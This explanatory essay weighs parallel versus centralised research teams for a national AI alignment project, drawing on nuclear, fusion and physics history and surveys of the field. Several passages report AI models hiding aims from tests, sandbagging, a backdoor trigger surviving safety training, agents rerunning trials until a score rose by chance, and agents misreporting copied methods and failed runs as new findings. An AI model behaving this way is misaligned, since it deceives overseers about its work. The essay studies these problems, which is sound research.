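Suppose each group had a 20 percent chance of producing a false ring, and their errors were unrelated. The chance of all four making that mistake would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. But if there was also a 5 percent chance that a shared assumption would lead them all to produce a false ring, the combined risk would be just over 5 percent, and adding groups could not bring it below 5 percent. Galison and colleagues make the same point about computer models in astronomy, which can agree because they all contain the same numerical error.

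They also point out that a collaboration can miss faint but real features if it reports only what every method finds. They suggest that physicists sometimes need to search for one specific effect, even though this makes it easier to find something that isn't there.

These arrangements protect against mistakes more than against a narrow choice of approaches. The four groups all tried to make a picture from the same data, and ATLAS and CMS ask many of the same questions. Within each collider collaboration, committees decide which papers to publish, and members settle disagreements before the results come out. Galison and colleagues warn that large collaborations can become conservative when work needs several approvals, which fits Sah and Stiglitz's analysis of hierarchies.

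However, formal hierarchy doesn't always determine who talks to whom. Galison and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 20,000 emails from one large particle physics collaboration. Although the collaboration was managed from the top down, the analysis found smaller communities within a fairly dense network that was less hierarchical than most.

Research based on Zollman's work and related models suggests that limiting communication for a time may have helped the imaging groups. The groups' agreement is good evidence for the ring, but it can't show whether working together would have led them to a mistake.

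### Fusion with less money

Fusion researchers try to produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei in a very hot gas called a plasma. A tokamak holds the plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. A mirror machine holds it in a straight tube, with stronger magnetic fields at the ends to keep it from escaping.

By the 1970s most major American fusion laboratories were concentrating on tokamaks, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked on a rival design, the magnetic mirror. The government approved a large mirror machine there partly to preserve an alternative. Edwin Kintner, a senior energy official at the time, later said he had wanted the tokamak researchers "to have to look over their shoulders", according to Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility*. Scientists disagreed about whether results from smaller machines justified building one so large.

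On 21 February 1986 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory held a ceremony to mark the completion of its magnetic fusion machine. The government shut it down the same day, before anyone had run it. Energy Secretary John Herrington wrote to the programme's director that "budget pressures" had forced the decision and that it was perhaps not the best use of the nation's talent. The laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion* puts the cost at $372 million and lists fading interest in alternative energy after the crisis of the 1970s as another reason for the shutdown.

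The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, which gives a lower cost of $246 million, reports that the Department of Energy closed the machine in favour of more promising tokamaks. The two explanations are compatible, because the department had to save money and the mirror machine was a weaker candidate for the remaining funds. The cuts had begun before the machine was finished. In 1984 *Physics Today* reported that the machine's operating budget would fall by $15 million, while the largest American tokamak would lose $9 million.

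The US fusion programme continued to narrow its focus to one device design, the tokamak. In 1990 the government cancelled a $75 million machine of another design that was three-quarters complete. *The Fusion Energy Program* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment report for Congress, concluded that the programme had come to focus on tokamaks mainly for budgetary rather than technical reasons. The Department of Energy had told Congress that limited funds had forced it to narrow the programme "prematurely".

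There was also a good case for concentrating on the tokamak. No other magnetic design had matched its results for plasma temperature, density and confinement. The Office of Technology Assessment found that only one alternative, the stellarator, had enough theory and data behind it to justify a large experiment. The next step for tokamaks, the international reactor ITER, would cost about $10 billion, split equally among four partners. The American share of $2.5 billion was nearly seven times the annual US fusion energy budget of $373 million. Dividing that budget among several designs might have left all of them below the scale they needed.

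But research on other designs could have continued without building giant machines for all of them. The Department of Energy estimated that a healthy programme of alternatives would cost about $100 million a year, more than a quarter of the budget. Some researchers proposed a broad theoretical study that would take less than 1 percent. Laboratories could also have used existing equipment to resume and expand experiments on two neglected designs for under $5 million.

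Concentrating on tokamaks did not protect them from later cuts. In April 1997 the largest American tokamak, at Princeton, also closed for lack of federal money, as the Los Angeles Times' *Officials Pull Plug on Key Fusion Reactor* (1997) reported. A smaller budget can therefore narrow a programme without protecting funding for the approach it concentrates on.

Other funders preserved some of the variety. Japan and Germany were pursuing large stellarators. In the United States, the nuclear weapons budget paid for most of the research on a very different approach, compressing tiny fuel pellets with lasers or other beams. In December 2022 a laser facility at Livermore became the first to get more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the target. Lasers may not be the best basis for a power station, but the approach reached this milestone because officials supported it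 for weapons research.

Closing the mirror machine may have been the right decision, but it ended the experiments that could have shown otherwise, so nobody can tell how the machine would have performed.

### How far the comparison holds

These projects could tell whether they had succeeded more easily than an alignment project could. When the Manhattan Project began, physicists already knew that a nuclear chain reaction was possible in principle, although they were very unsure of the details. When Groves asked how accurately they could estimate the material needed for a bomb, they said within a factor of ten, and he compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. Experiments gradually reduced the uncertainty. One measurement ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb, and a test in the desert showed that implosion worked.

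Particle physicists have a similarly clear standard. They claim a discovery only when chance alone would produce such a strong signal about once in 3.5 million experiments. Alignment researchers have no agreed test of this kind. The director of an alignment project might therefore have no result like the plutonium measurement to show when to move everyone to the backup.

Successful projects are also easier to remember than failures. Lenfle chose the Manhattan Project partly because it produced a major breakthrough, and by 1959 economists were citing it as an example of parallel research. But a project can run several approaches and find that none work. To learn how much parallel teams help, researchers would need to compare large projects that used them with similar projects that did not, including little-known failures. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of parallel teams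 from that of money in projects such as the Manhattan Project, which had plenty of both.

Several critics have objected to the nuclear comparison more generally. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that the comparison is misdirecting AI policy. She thinks writers have paid too little attention to three parts of it: who controls the technology, how safety works, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. Examining them, in her view, shows that the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A project organised as a race would leave less time for this.

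Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. An important difference, she says, is that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful system for the public to use and improve. The Manhattan Project's leaders had to decide how to build a weapon for one government. They did not have to make it safe for millions of users, so their success is weak evidence about how to organise research on that problem.

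The historian Adam Tooze objects that the comparison is too comforting. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people in uncertain times choose stories from history with reassuring endings, such as a nuclear arms race that governments managed to control. In a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), he adds that AI came out of private companies and the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. Groves could build new plants and hire contractors to run them for the government. A national AI project would have to deal with companies that already own the computers, employ the researchers and have a commercial interest in which approaches survive.

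## How varied alignment research is today

By one recent count, a national alignment project would inherit about 70 lines of research. Nobody agrees on how many of them are distinct ideas.

The count comes from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which maps work published in the year to 30 November 2025. The review covers somewhat more than alignment because it includes tests of what models can do, though it leaves out most work on policy and misuse. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. Their staffing figures are rough and are given in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

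| Kind of research | What researchers do | Examples, with estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box methods | Shape or restrict a model's behaviour, mostly without studying its insides | Adjusting current models through training (more than 500); control (5–50) |
| Interpretability | Study or change a model's internal computations | Reverse engineering (100–200); detecting lies (10–50) |
| Safety by construction | Design systems that come with assurances about their outputs | Systems with formal guarantees (10–100); Scientist AI (1–10) |
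| Using AI to align AI | Have AI systems supervise or explain other AI systems | Weaker models supervising stronger ones (2–20) |
| Theory | Work out mathematically what agents, goals and concepts are | A theory of agents that covers both humans and AI (3); a theory of how concepts form (1–10) |
| Multi-agent work | Align groups of AI systems, or fit AI into human institutions | Theory of how several AI systems interact (10) |
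| Evaluations | Measure what models can do and tend to do | Tests of abilities (more than 100); tests for hidden bad aims (30–60) |

The eight theoretical agendas with a staffing estimate have between 14 and 73 people in total, fewer than reverse-engineer models. This unevenness can make a field less varied than its list of approaches suggests. Suppose half of all researchers follow one approach and the rest are spread evenly over 69 others. Two researchers picked at random would have about a 25 percent chance of following the same approach, as they would if the field were divided equally among four approaches. But a small approach can matter a great deal, as the implosion group at Los Alamos did.

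### Three approaches that disagree

The largest approach is iterative alignment, in which developers train a model, look at how it behaves, and adjust the training to get more of the behaviour they want. They are betting that progress will be fairly smooth, that dangerous abilities will be harder to produce than good behaviour, and that models will not suddenly become skilled at deceiving their developers.

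Control researchers instead suppose that a model has bad aims and is actively trying to get around its safeguards. They look for procedures that get useful work out of the model while preventing sabotage. For example, a weaker, trusted model might check the stronger model's work. If the procedures work, a developer can use the model without knowing whether its training succeeded.

Scientist AI, an approach led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would avoid building agents. The system would model the world and report its uncertainty, but would not pursue goals of its own. People could use it for science, or to check the actions that other AI systems propose.

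Evidence that models can hide their aims during training would count against iterative alignment and in favour of control. Evidence that useful AI has to pursue goals would count against Scientist AI but would not affect the other two. A field with all three approaches is therefore better protected against a single mistaken assumption than one with three versions of the same approach.

### Why 70 labels are not 70 ideas

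An agenda, as Arb Research uses the term, may be a shared method, a shared aim, or a group of people who work together. One OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, appears under three agendas: shaping a model's character, explaining why narrow bad training can make a model behave badly in general, and comparing models before and after extra training. The reviewers also split and merged agendas after the previous year's edition, so the total partly reflects how they chose to divide the research. They tried using software to group the papers instead, but it did not do this well. The label "iterative alignment" covers hundreds of people who may disagree about a great deal.

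Different agendas can also depend on the same assumption. More than a dozen involve interpretability, and most of these study the kind of neural network that companies build now. One small group of theorists objects that later AI may run on a very different kind of computation, in which case tools for reading or steering today's models would not transfer.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI keeps its present design, and that ten interpretability methods each have a 10 percent chance of working if it does and no chance if it doesn't. The chance that at least one works is about 33 percent, and adding similar methods could never raise it above 50 percent. An eleventh would add less than 2 percentage points, while an unrelated approach with a 10 percent chance of working under either design would add nearly 7.

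Nobody can do this calculation for the real field, because nobody knows which assumptions are wrong or how many approaches depend on each. Arb Research comes closer by labelling many agendas according to how hard they assume alignment will be, from an optimistic case to a worst case. These labels are the reviewers' best guesses, and two agendas that both plan for the worst case could still fail for different reasons. A count of agendas reflects how researchers describe their work, so it can't be used to work out how many independent chances of success the field has.

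### How many people, and who employs them

The field is growing, but estimates of its size depend heavily on definitions. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work. The technical figure was about 300 in 2022. But Arb's figure for iterative alignment alone is more than 500, probably because it includes the company teams that prepare commercial models for release.

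Some people would count far fewer. *PSA*, an online post from 2026, has the heading "Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment". It lists the non-profit Alignment Research Center, a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered academics and independent researchers, and it treats most other safety research as indirect help. One commenter replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment research, if the count includes those who study honesty, oversight and interpretability in current models. The two sides mostly agree about who is doing what, but disagree about whether lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones, which is one of the field's main open questions.

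Companies dominate the largest approach, although safety is a small part of their work. At the five large AI companies that Arb Research compared, safety teams ranged from less than 1 percent of staff to less than 5 percent. Non-profits are prominent in other approaches, including Redwood Research in control and METR in testing how well AI works on its own. Academic groups do much of the work on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. Many of the theoretical agendas have a few researchers each, who work at small organisations or independently. The main government employer on Arb's list is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has more than 100 technical staff, though not all of them work on alignment.

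### Shared funders, training and models

Separate employers often depend on the same funders. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the news outlet Transformer. That sum covers much more than alignment. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder and paid for Arb's review.

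Arb lists Coefficient Giving, under its current or former name, as a funder of at least 25 agendas. These include interpretability, evaluations, systems with formal guarantees, and a mathematical theory of agents that three people are employed to work on. One funder can therefore support very different ideas, which is consistent with the models of central allocation. But if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, more than a third of Arb's agendas could be affected at once.

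Many newcomers also enter through the same few training programmes. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Transformer reports that much of the money for MATS and a similar programme, ARENA, comes from a small circle of donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Mentors probably pass on their views of which problems are worth studying, so a bigger intake won't necessarily bring a wider range of ideas.

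Limited access to models also constrains research. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable systems, and they keep the inner workings private. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to study such systems, although some company employees have little more access than academics. Joining a company can bring other limits. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process for publications, in which most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. Researchers who expected trouble getting a paper approved were less willing to start the project.

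Even so, the field does not always follow a leading laboratory. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into simpler parts that people might recognise, and gave the work lower priority. Arb Research still lists 44 publications and 50 to 100 people for research of this kind that year. Some of these projects must have begun before DeepMind published its results, so it is too early to tell whether researchers are persisting or only finishing what they started. But the case differs from that of Zollman's four medical researchers, who all abandoned a treatment after one round of bad luck.

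### What researchers think of the range

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Most did not think the field was on track to solve alignment or covered the range of plausible approaches well. More than 55 percent thought the field should draw on more disciplines.

The same researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, which were already popular, less keen on having AI do the alignment work, and least keen on theory. Berg and colleagues suspect that people prefer the first two because progress there is quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious. The researchers also predicted each other's preferences accurately. That knowledge could help them spread out across approaches, as in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations, or lead them to crowd together, as in Weatherall and O'Connor's.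 The survey can't show which is happening in alignment.

The sample came almost entirely from a notice on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, so it probably underrepresents people outside that community. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40 percent had been involved in the field for two years or more. The company behind the survey, AE Studio, pursues neglected approaches to alignment, so it has an interest in finding that the field needs them. The answers date from early 2024, before much of the work in Arb's review existed.

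### Too alike, or too scattered?

Transformer argues that the field is too insular. Researchers, funders and company staff often live in the same few cities, share offices and friends, and publish on their own forums, where a few ideas can dominate. Its main example is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer models in detail. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge "misguided" and attributes it to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods.

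The article also cites a paper that compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The paper warns that a close-knit group who expect dangerous AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. There is some reason to take this seriously, since Danchev and colleagues found that claims resting on a few connected scientists were less likely to replicate. But close ties also let researchers trade results within days, whereas the fastest conferences take about three months.

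Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has nearly the opposite complaint, that alignment researchers' work does not "stack". If it did, four times as many skilled people would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each newcomer with a promising vision sets off in a new direction. Assistants might make one of these people twice as fast, but another leader with a different vision would not speed that person up. Soares tried several ways to get such people to work in the same direction, and failed. He considers pursuing separate directions a healthy way for a field to grow, because there are many possible ideas and researchers need their own intuitions to make progress, but he worries that it takes too long.

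In Soares's simplest illustration, every approach would succeed after exactly 30 years, so adding approaches would not bring the answer any closer. He accepts that real approaches would take different lengths of time, and the benefit of variety depends on how much those times differ. Suppose each approach needs 20 years of groundwork, followed by a wait for a breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year and takes 10 years on average. A single approach would take 30 years on average. With ten independent approaches, the first would succeed after about 21 years on average, because the wait would fall to about one year but the groundwork would still take 20.

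Soares's examples were mostly theorists, and at least two of them, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, still appear under separate agendas in Arb Research's review. But theorists sometimes converge. Arb quotes Abram Demski, who saw research partnerships drift apart for a decade before he and his usual colleagues found that their separate work had led them to "a shared space".

Both complaints could be accurate. Researchers may have similar backgrounds and funders while theorists among them pursue ideas that don't combine, and a field whose members are closely connected can still miss work from neighbouring disciplines. The remedies differ. Wider sharing could reduce reinvention, especially if it reached outsiders. Putting everyone under one director would not necessarily solve the problem Soares describes, because people who can make progress only on their own ideas would not speed up work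 on anyone else's. Groups could instead agree on terms, share their failures and test each other's claims while keeping their own methods.

### A government fund for many groups

The UK's Alignment Project pools money for alignment research without bringing the researchers together. AISI launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. For comparison, Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the project's total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

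The 16 partners listed in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* include Canadian and Australian government bodies, charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients can also get computing power and advice from AISI's alignment researchers, but they stay at their own institutions.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two broad questions for applicants: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try to. AISI divided these into problems for particular disciplines, from the most theoretical to the most practical, and also invited ideas outside its list.

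The 60 winning projects draw on fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues are studying how rules and incentives could govern AI systems, and how choosing what a system remembers might shape its behaviour. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, also received a grant, for Scientist AI.

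The first two projects suggest that a government fund can bring in people and methods from outside the usual alignment community. The third is less of a departure, because two of the partners, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, already funded Scientist AI. OpenAI is providing about a fifth of the total, so the fund is not fully independent of the companies whose systems it is meant to make safe.

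UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and funded about one in 13 of all applicants. It judged proposals on feasibility and the strength of the team as well as innovation. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the shortlist. By Sah and Stiglitz's reasoning, these stages may have led the fund to reject some good proposals. An unusual idea had one chance with this fund but might have had 16 if each partner had run its own competition, although many of the partners also give money separately.

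Applications are now closed. UK AISI considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

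## What happens when one AI system does much of the research

UK AISI funds 60 projects at separate institutions. If every team used the same AI model to suggest ideas, write code and judge results, together they might explore a narrower range of ideas than 60 teams working without it, because they could all miss an approach that the model overlooks. Conversely, a single project that runs several different models could get more varied suggestions than ten independent laboratories that all rely on one model.

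Suppose model X proposes a certain unusual approach 1 percent of the time when asked for ideas, and model Y proposes it 20 percent of the time. If ten laboratories each ask X once, the chance that at least one of them gets the suggestion is about 10 percent. If one project instead asks X and Y five times each, the chance is about 69 percent.

### A hundred teams with the same adviser

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated 100 research teams on the rugged landscapes of the NK model to find out when shared AI advice narrows research. Each team's method consisted of 20 yes-or-no choices. The AI could advise on ten of them, such as which machine-learning method to use in a search for new drugs. The other ten represented matters that AI handles less well, such as how to involve patients in a trial.

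Each team could change only 5, 10 or 15 of the choices without help. In each round, a team had a 10 or 20 percent chance of copying the most successful team it was linked to. Otherwise it either asked the AI for advice or tried changing one choice itself. It accepted a change only if the change improved its results.

In the basic version, the AI advised every team to copy the ten settings of whichever team was doing best, without considering the asking team's other ten choices. In the bean example, the gardener with the best harvest sows early, covers the plants and waters them daily. If a gardener who does none of these things started watering daily but changed nothing else, the harvest would fall from 5 kg to 4 kg.

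Fazelpour and colleagues measured variety by counting the choices on which each pair of teams differed, averaging over all pairs, and adding up the averages from every round. Two random methods differ on about 10 of the 20 choices. If the average falls steadily from 10 to zero, the total is about 100 over 20 rounds and about 200 over 40. The measure therefore reflects how long the teams stay different as well as how different they are. It gives every choice equal weight, so it doesn't distinguish a disagreement about basic assumptions from one about details.

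| Type of advice | What the AI recommends | Variety compared with no AI | Final results compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The ten settings of the best team | 25 percent lower on average | Better only if the two halves of the problem are largely separate and teams use AI moderately |
| Randomised | The ten settings of a random team from the top tenth | Lower | Better if the halves are largely separate, even with heavy use |
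| Personalised | The one change that would help the asking team most | About the same or slightly higher with light use | Better for a wide range of problems |

Uniform advice worked when at least 80 percent of the dependencies between choices fell within one half of the problem, so that a team could safely change one half without considering the other. At 70 percent or less, it made little difference, and heavy use made the results worse. Even on problems that suited it, its benefits shrank as teams used it more, because they all moved to the leader's settings before anyone had found better ones. Teams rejected advice that didn't fit, but they had still used up a round in which they could have tried something themselves.

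Uniform AI advice harmed the most capable teams most. Teams that could change 15 choices on their own made faster progress at first with the advice, but often finished with worse results than similar teams without AI. Teams that could change only 5 still gained a little, because the AI covered choices they could not explore.

Personalised advice did better mainly because it suited the team that asked for it. Fazelpour and colleagues checked this with another version of the AI. Like the uniform AI, it recommended a whole set of ten settings, but it picked the set that would work best with the team's other choices. This version also did much better than the uniform AI. Personalised advice helped less when the halves were completely separate, and randomised advice then did slightly better. Teams gained more from personalised advice if they focused their own efforts on the choices the AI could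 not advise on.

The results are probably too favourable to personalised advice. The simulated AI had access to each team's entire method and the exact effect of every change it considered, although a version that sometimes recommended a random change did only slightly worse. Teams also recognised bad advice immediately, whereas real researchers may follow it for a long time, especially when they ask for help because they know little about the subject. Researchers would also have to write down many assumptions they usually leave unstated to get personalised advice. One project could require this of all its teams, but competing companies might refuse to give a shared system so much information.

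The simulation also leaves out the problem in the example of models X and Y, which is that an AI model may seldom propose certain approaches. The simulation's uniform AI has no bias toward any approach and only passes on what the leading team is doing. The harm comes from everyone copying the same team, as in earlier models of imitation.

### Narrower topics in the natural sciences

In publication records, AI use is associated with a narrower range of topics, though mostly for older kinds of AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers (0.75 percent) that had used AI.

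A second model gave each paper a position in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects are close together. Hao and colleagues sampled papers and measured how much of the space they covered. AI papers covered 4.63 percent less than other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

AI use was also associated with 22 percent less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. Many scientists write about the same popular topic, but those who cite the same work engage little with each other's papers, so more of the research overlaps.

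Individual scientists still have good reasons to use AI. Scientists who used it published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Like March's fast learners, they may reduce the variety that everyone depends on, even as they benefit individually.

The 4.63 percent figure compares papers that use AI with other papers. Science as a whole has not necessarily narrowed by that much, because papers that use AI are a small share of the total. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Research that uses AI tends to concentrate on topics with plentiful data, and scientists may have taken up AI because they already worked on such topics. Most of the papers date from before modern language models, although early results for these models were similar. The study left out computer science, which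 includes most alignment research.

### Agents that reuse existing methods

The research organisation Epoch AI directly tested whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own, can invent new methods in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to develop a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

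Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain by a generous measure, but only 15 percent after Epoch AI adjusted for how much it slowed training. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying methods the model had already learned. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance.

The models' write-ups presented their methods as new and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them. Anyone who counted a project's approaches from such write-ups would overestimate how many it had.

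These results come from one task. Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. Models newer than the two in the main test had probably learned about the human technique during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that technique without mentioning it, but still did not match the original.

Other Epoch AI tests suggest that having ideas may be easier for models than testing them. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. If many teams used the same model to design their experiments, they might all make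 a mistake like this, and their matching results would look like confirmation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including these two newer ones, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

A much larger experiment had a similar result. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages. They checked results reliably when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas.

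Although 35 laboratories took part, about two-thirds of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, so two agents picked at random would both be running on Claude about 44 percent of the time. But new ideas may have been scarce for other reasons. People chose the research topics, and most experiments were on fairly small language models, so that others could check every result by running code.

### Roles, dissent and fresh starts

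A simple way to seek variety is to give copies of one model different roles or tell them to disagree. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* tested both on groups of five copies. Each group discussed a false claim, for example that eating only lemons cures cancer, and then received a correction. The table gives the share of 310 discussions in which the group then rejected the claim.

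| Treatment | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 43.9 percent | 27.1 percent |
| Fixed roles, such as sceptic or synthesiser | 35.8 percent | Not tested |
| Orders to dissent at random times | 57.4 percent | 27.1 percent |
| Orders to dissent when answers became too alike | 61.6 percent | 26.1 percent |

The GPT-4o mini results fit the idea of transient diversity, although the timing of the orders made no clear difference.

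Gemini's answers also became more varied after an order to dissent, but its groups seldom changed position for long. In a sample of its responses, 94 percent kept the false claim and defended it in a new way, compared with 24 percent for GPT-4o mini. Five agents can therefore give five different arguments for the same mistake, which a measure of how varied their answers are would not show.

Both models are old and fairly small, and newer ones may respond differently. GPT-4o mini also judged whether the groups had rejected the claim, including the groups made up of GPT-4o mini agents. The task was easier than research in one important way, because someone gave the agents the right answer. Since each group used only one model, the experiment can't show whether mixing models would work better than assigning roles.

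Copies of one model can pursue different solutions. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) found that separate runs of the same research agent on the same task often stopped improving at very different scores, and that much more computing did not close the gaps. Each run tended to stay within a group of similar solutions, which Papailiopoulos calls an "idea basin".

Papailiopoulos's remedy periodically splits an agent into several copies. Each copy keeps the files from the work so far but starts with an empty conversation. After a fixed period, the agent continues from the copy with the highest score. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, this method scored 66.0 percent higher than a single run with the same total computing, and 44.4 percent higher than running several copies separately and keeping the best result. These figures imply that running separate copies was only about 15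 percent better than a single run.

The method resembles the intermittent contact that helped the groups Bernstein and colleagues studied, because the copies work apart for a time and then build on the best result. If the score is misleading, though, the method would repeatedly discard the better work.

### What cheap AI labour could add

AI could also widen research by making it affordable to pursue ideas that nobody would pay a person to work on. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that varied groups of AI agents would explore more possibilities than a single very capable system and would be slower to settle on a wrong answer. They think AI agents would gain at least as much as people do from working in varied groups, at a lower cost. Some agents could check evidence carefully while others pursued speculative ideas, whereas one researcher would find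 it difficult to do both.

Their case rests largely on models such as Zollman's and on historical examples, including the disputed account of stomach ulcers. It also favors agents that think differently from one another, so it gives little support to running thousands of identical ones. However, asking a single model repeatedly can make up for its strong preference. If model X proposes the unusual approach 1 percent of the time, asking it 300 times gives about a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Repetition won't help if X never proposes the approach.

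Someone still has to test the suggestions. Suppose a project can test ten unlikely ideas with human staff or 100 with AI, and each idea has a 1 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works rises from about 10 percent to 63 percent. But if 5 percent of the bad ideas wrongly pass, the 100 tests will produce about five false successes for every real one. The larger search is therefore much more useful if AI can also do the checking. The 936 agents were reliable when they ran code, which is encouraging, but Epoch AI's staff had to check every result from Fable 5 and Sol themselves.

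*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. It can start from code that people provide or search more openly without it, and Clune reports that it produces diverse ideas either way. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a conference workshop that accepts 70 percent of submissions. This is evidence that the system can produce a competent paper, but not that its ideas are more varied than those of human researchers.

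Some experiments would also remain expensive even with cheap labour. Owen and Bye's agents used thousands of dollars of computing to look for one technique, and testing methods on the largest models would cost far more. In such research, AI could produce many more proposals than a project could afford to test, so choosing which ones get computing power would matter even more.

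## Whether the findings apply to a national alignment project

Zollman's simulated researchers can trust their results if they collect enough of them. They learn about a method only when someone uses it, and they never return to a method that everyone has dropped. They must all end up using the same method, but they have as long as they need. Alignment researchers differ on each of these points. Some of the differences strengthen the case for keeping teams apart, and others weaken it.

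### Can researchers tell what works?

Alignment researchers can observe some failures directly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a national project track how often models cheat on their training goals, deceive people, or give in to users who try to talk them out of their safeguards. If remedies for these failures kept working as models grew, that would be evidence that alignment is fairly easy.

Other failures may not appear in a test. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell testing from real use, so a model might hide its aims or deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes an experiment on a model that misbehaved only when a certain trigger appeared in its instructions, so tests without the trigger would have shown nothing wrong. Three standard kinds of safety training, used together, could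 fail to remove the behaviour.

Collecting more data reduces chance errors, but not errors caused by a flawed test. Suppose models trained by a good method pass a safety test 80 percent of the time, while models trained by a bad method learn to recognise the test and pass 90 percent of the time. Ten tests of each method might favour the good one by luck, but a thousand would almost certainly favour the bad one. Separating the teams wouldn't help if they all used this test, because each would eventually reach the same wrong conclusion, though a team using a different kind of test might not.

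If alignment results are merely noisy, the field resembles Zollman's model, and there is a case for keeping teams apart for a while. If the tests are misleading, a project gains more from varied tests and critics who can examine them than from separating teams. Hastings-Woodhouse favors a single set of danger thresholds for a whole project, since no competitor could gain by using weaker ones. The project could share those thresholds and still have several teams measure the danger in different ways.

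Even good tests may not settle arguments about risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects people to disagree about which models to block, given the state of the science. A director would therefore have to choose between approaches while competent people still disagreed about the evidence.

### What one approach reveals about another

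Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven conditions could cause each to fail. Their analysis relies more on argument than on experiment, and they call it exploratory. The table gives their judgements on six of the techniques and four of the conditions.

| Technique | High cost | Models that hide their aims early in training | AI systems that collude | Work that is as hard to judge as to do |
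|---|---|---|---|---|
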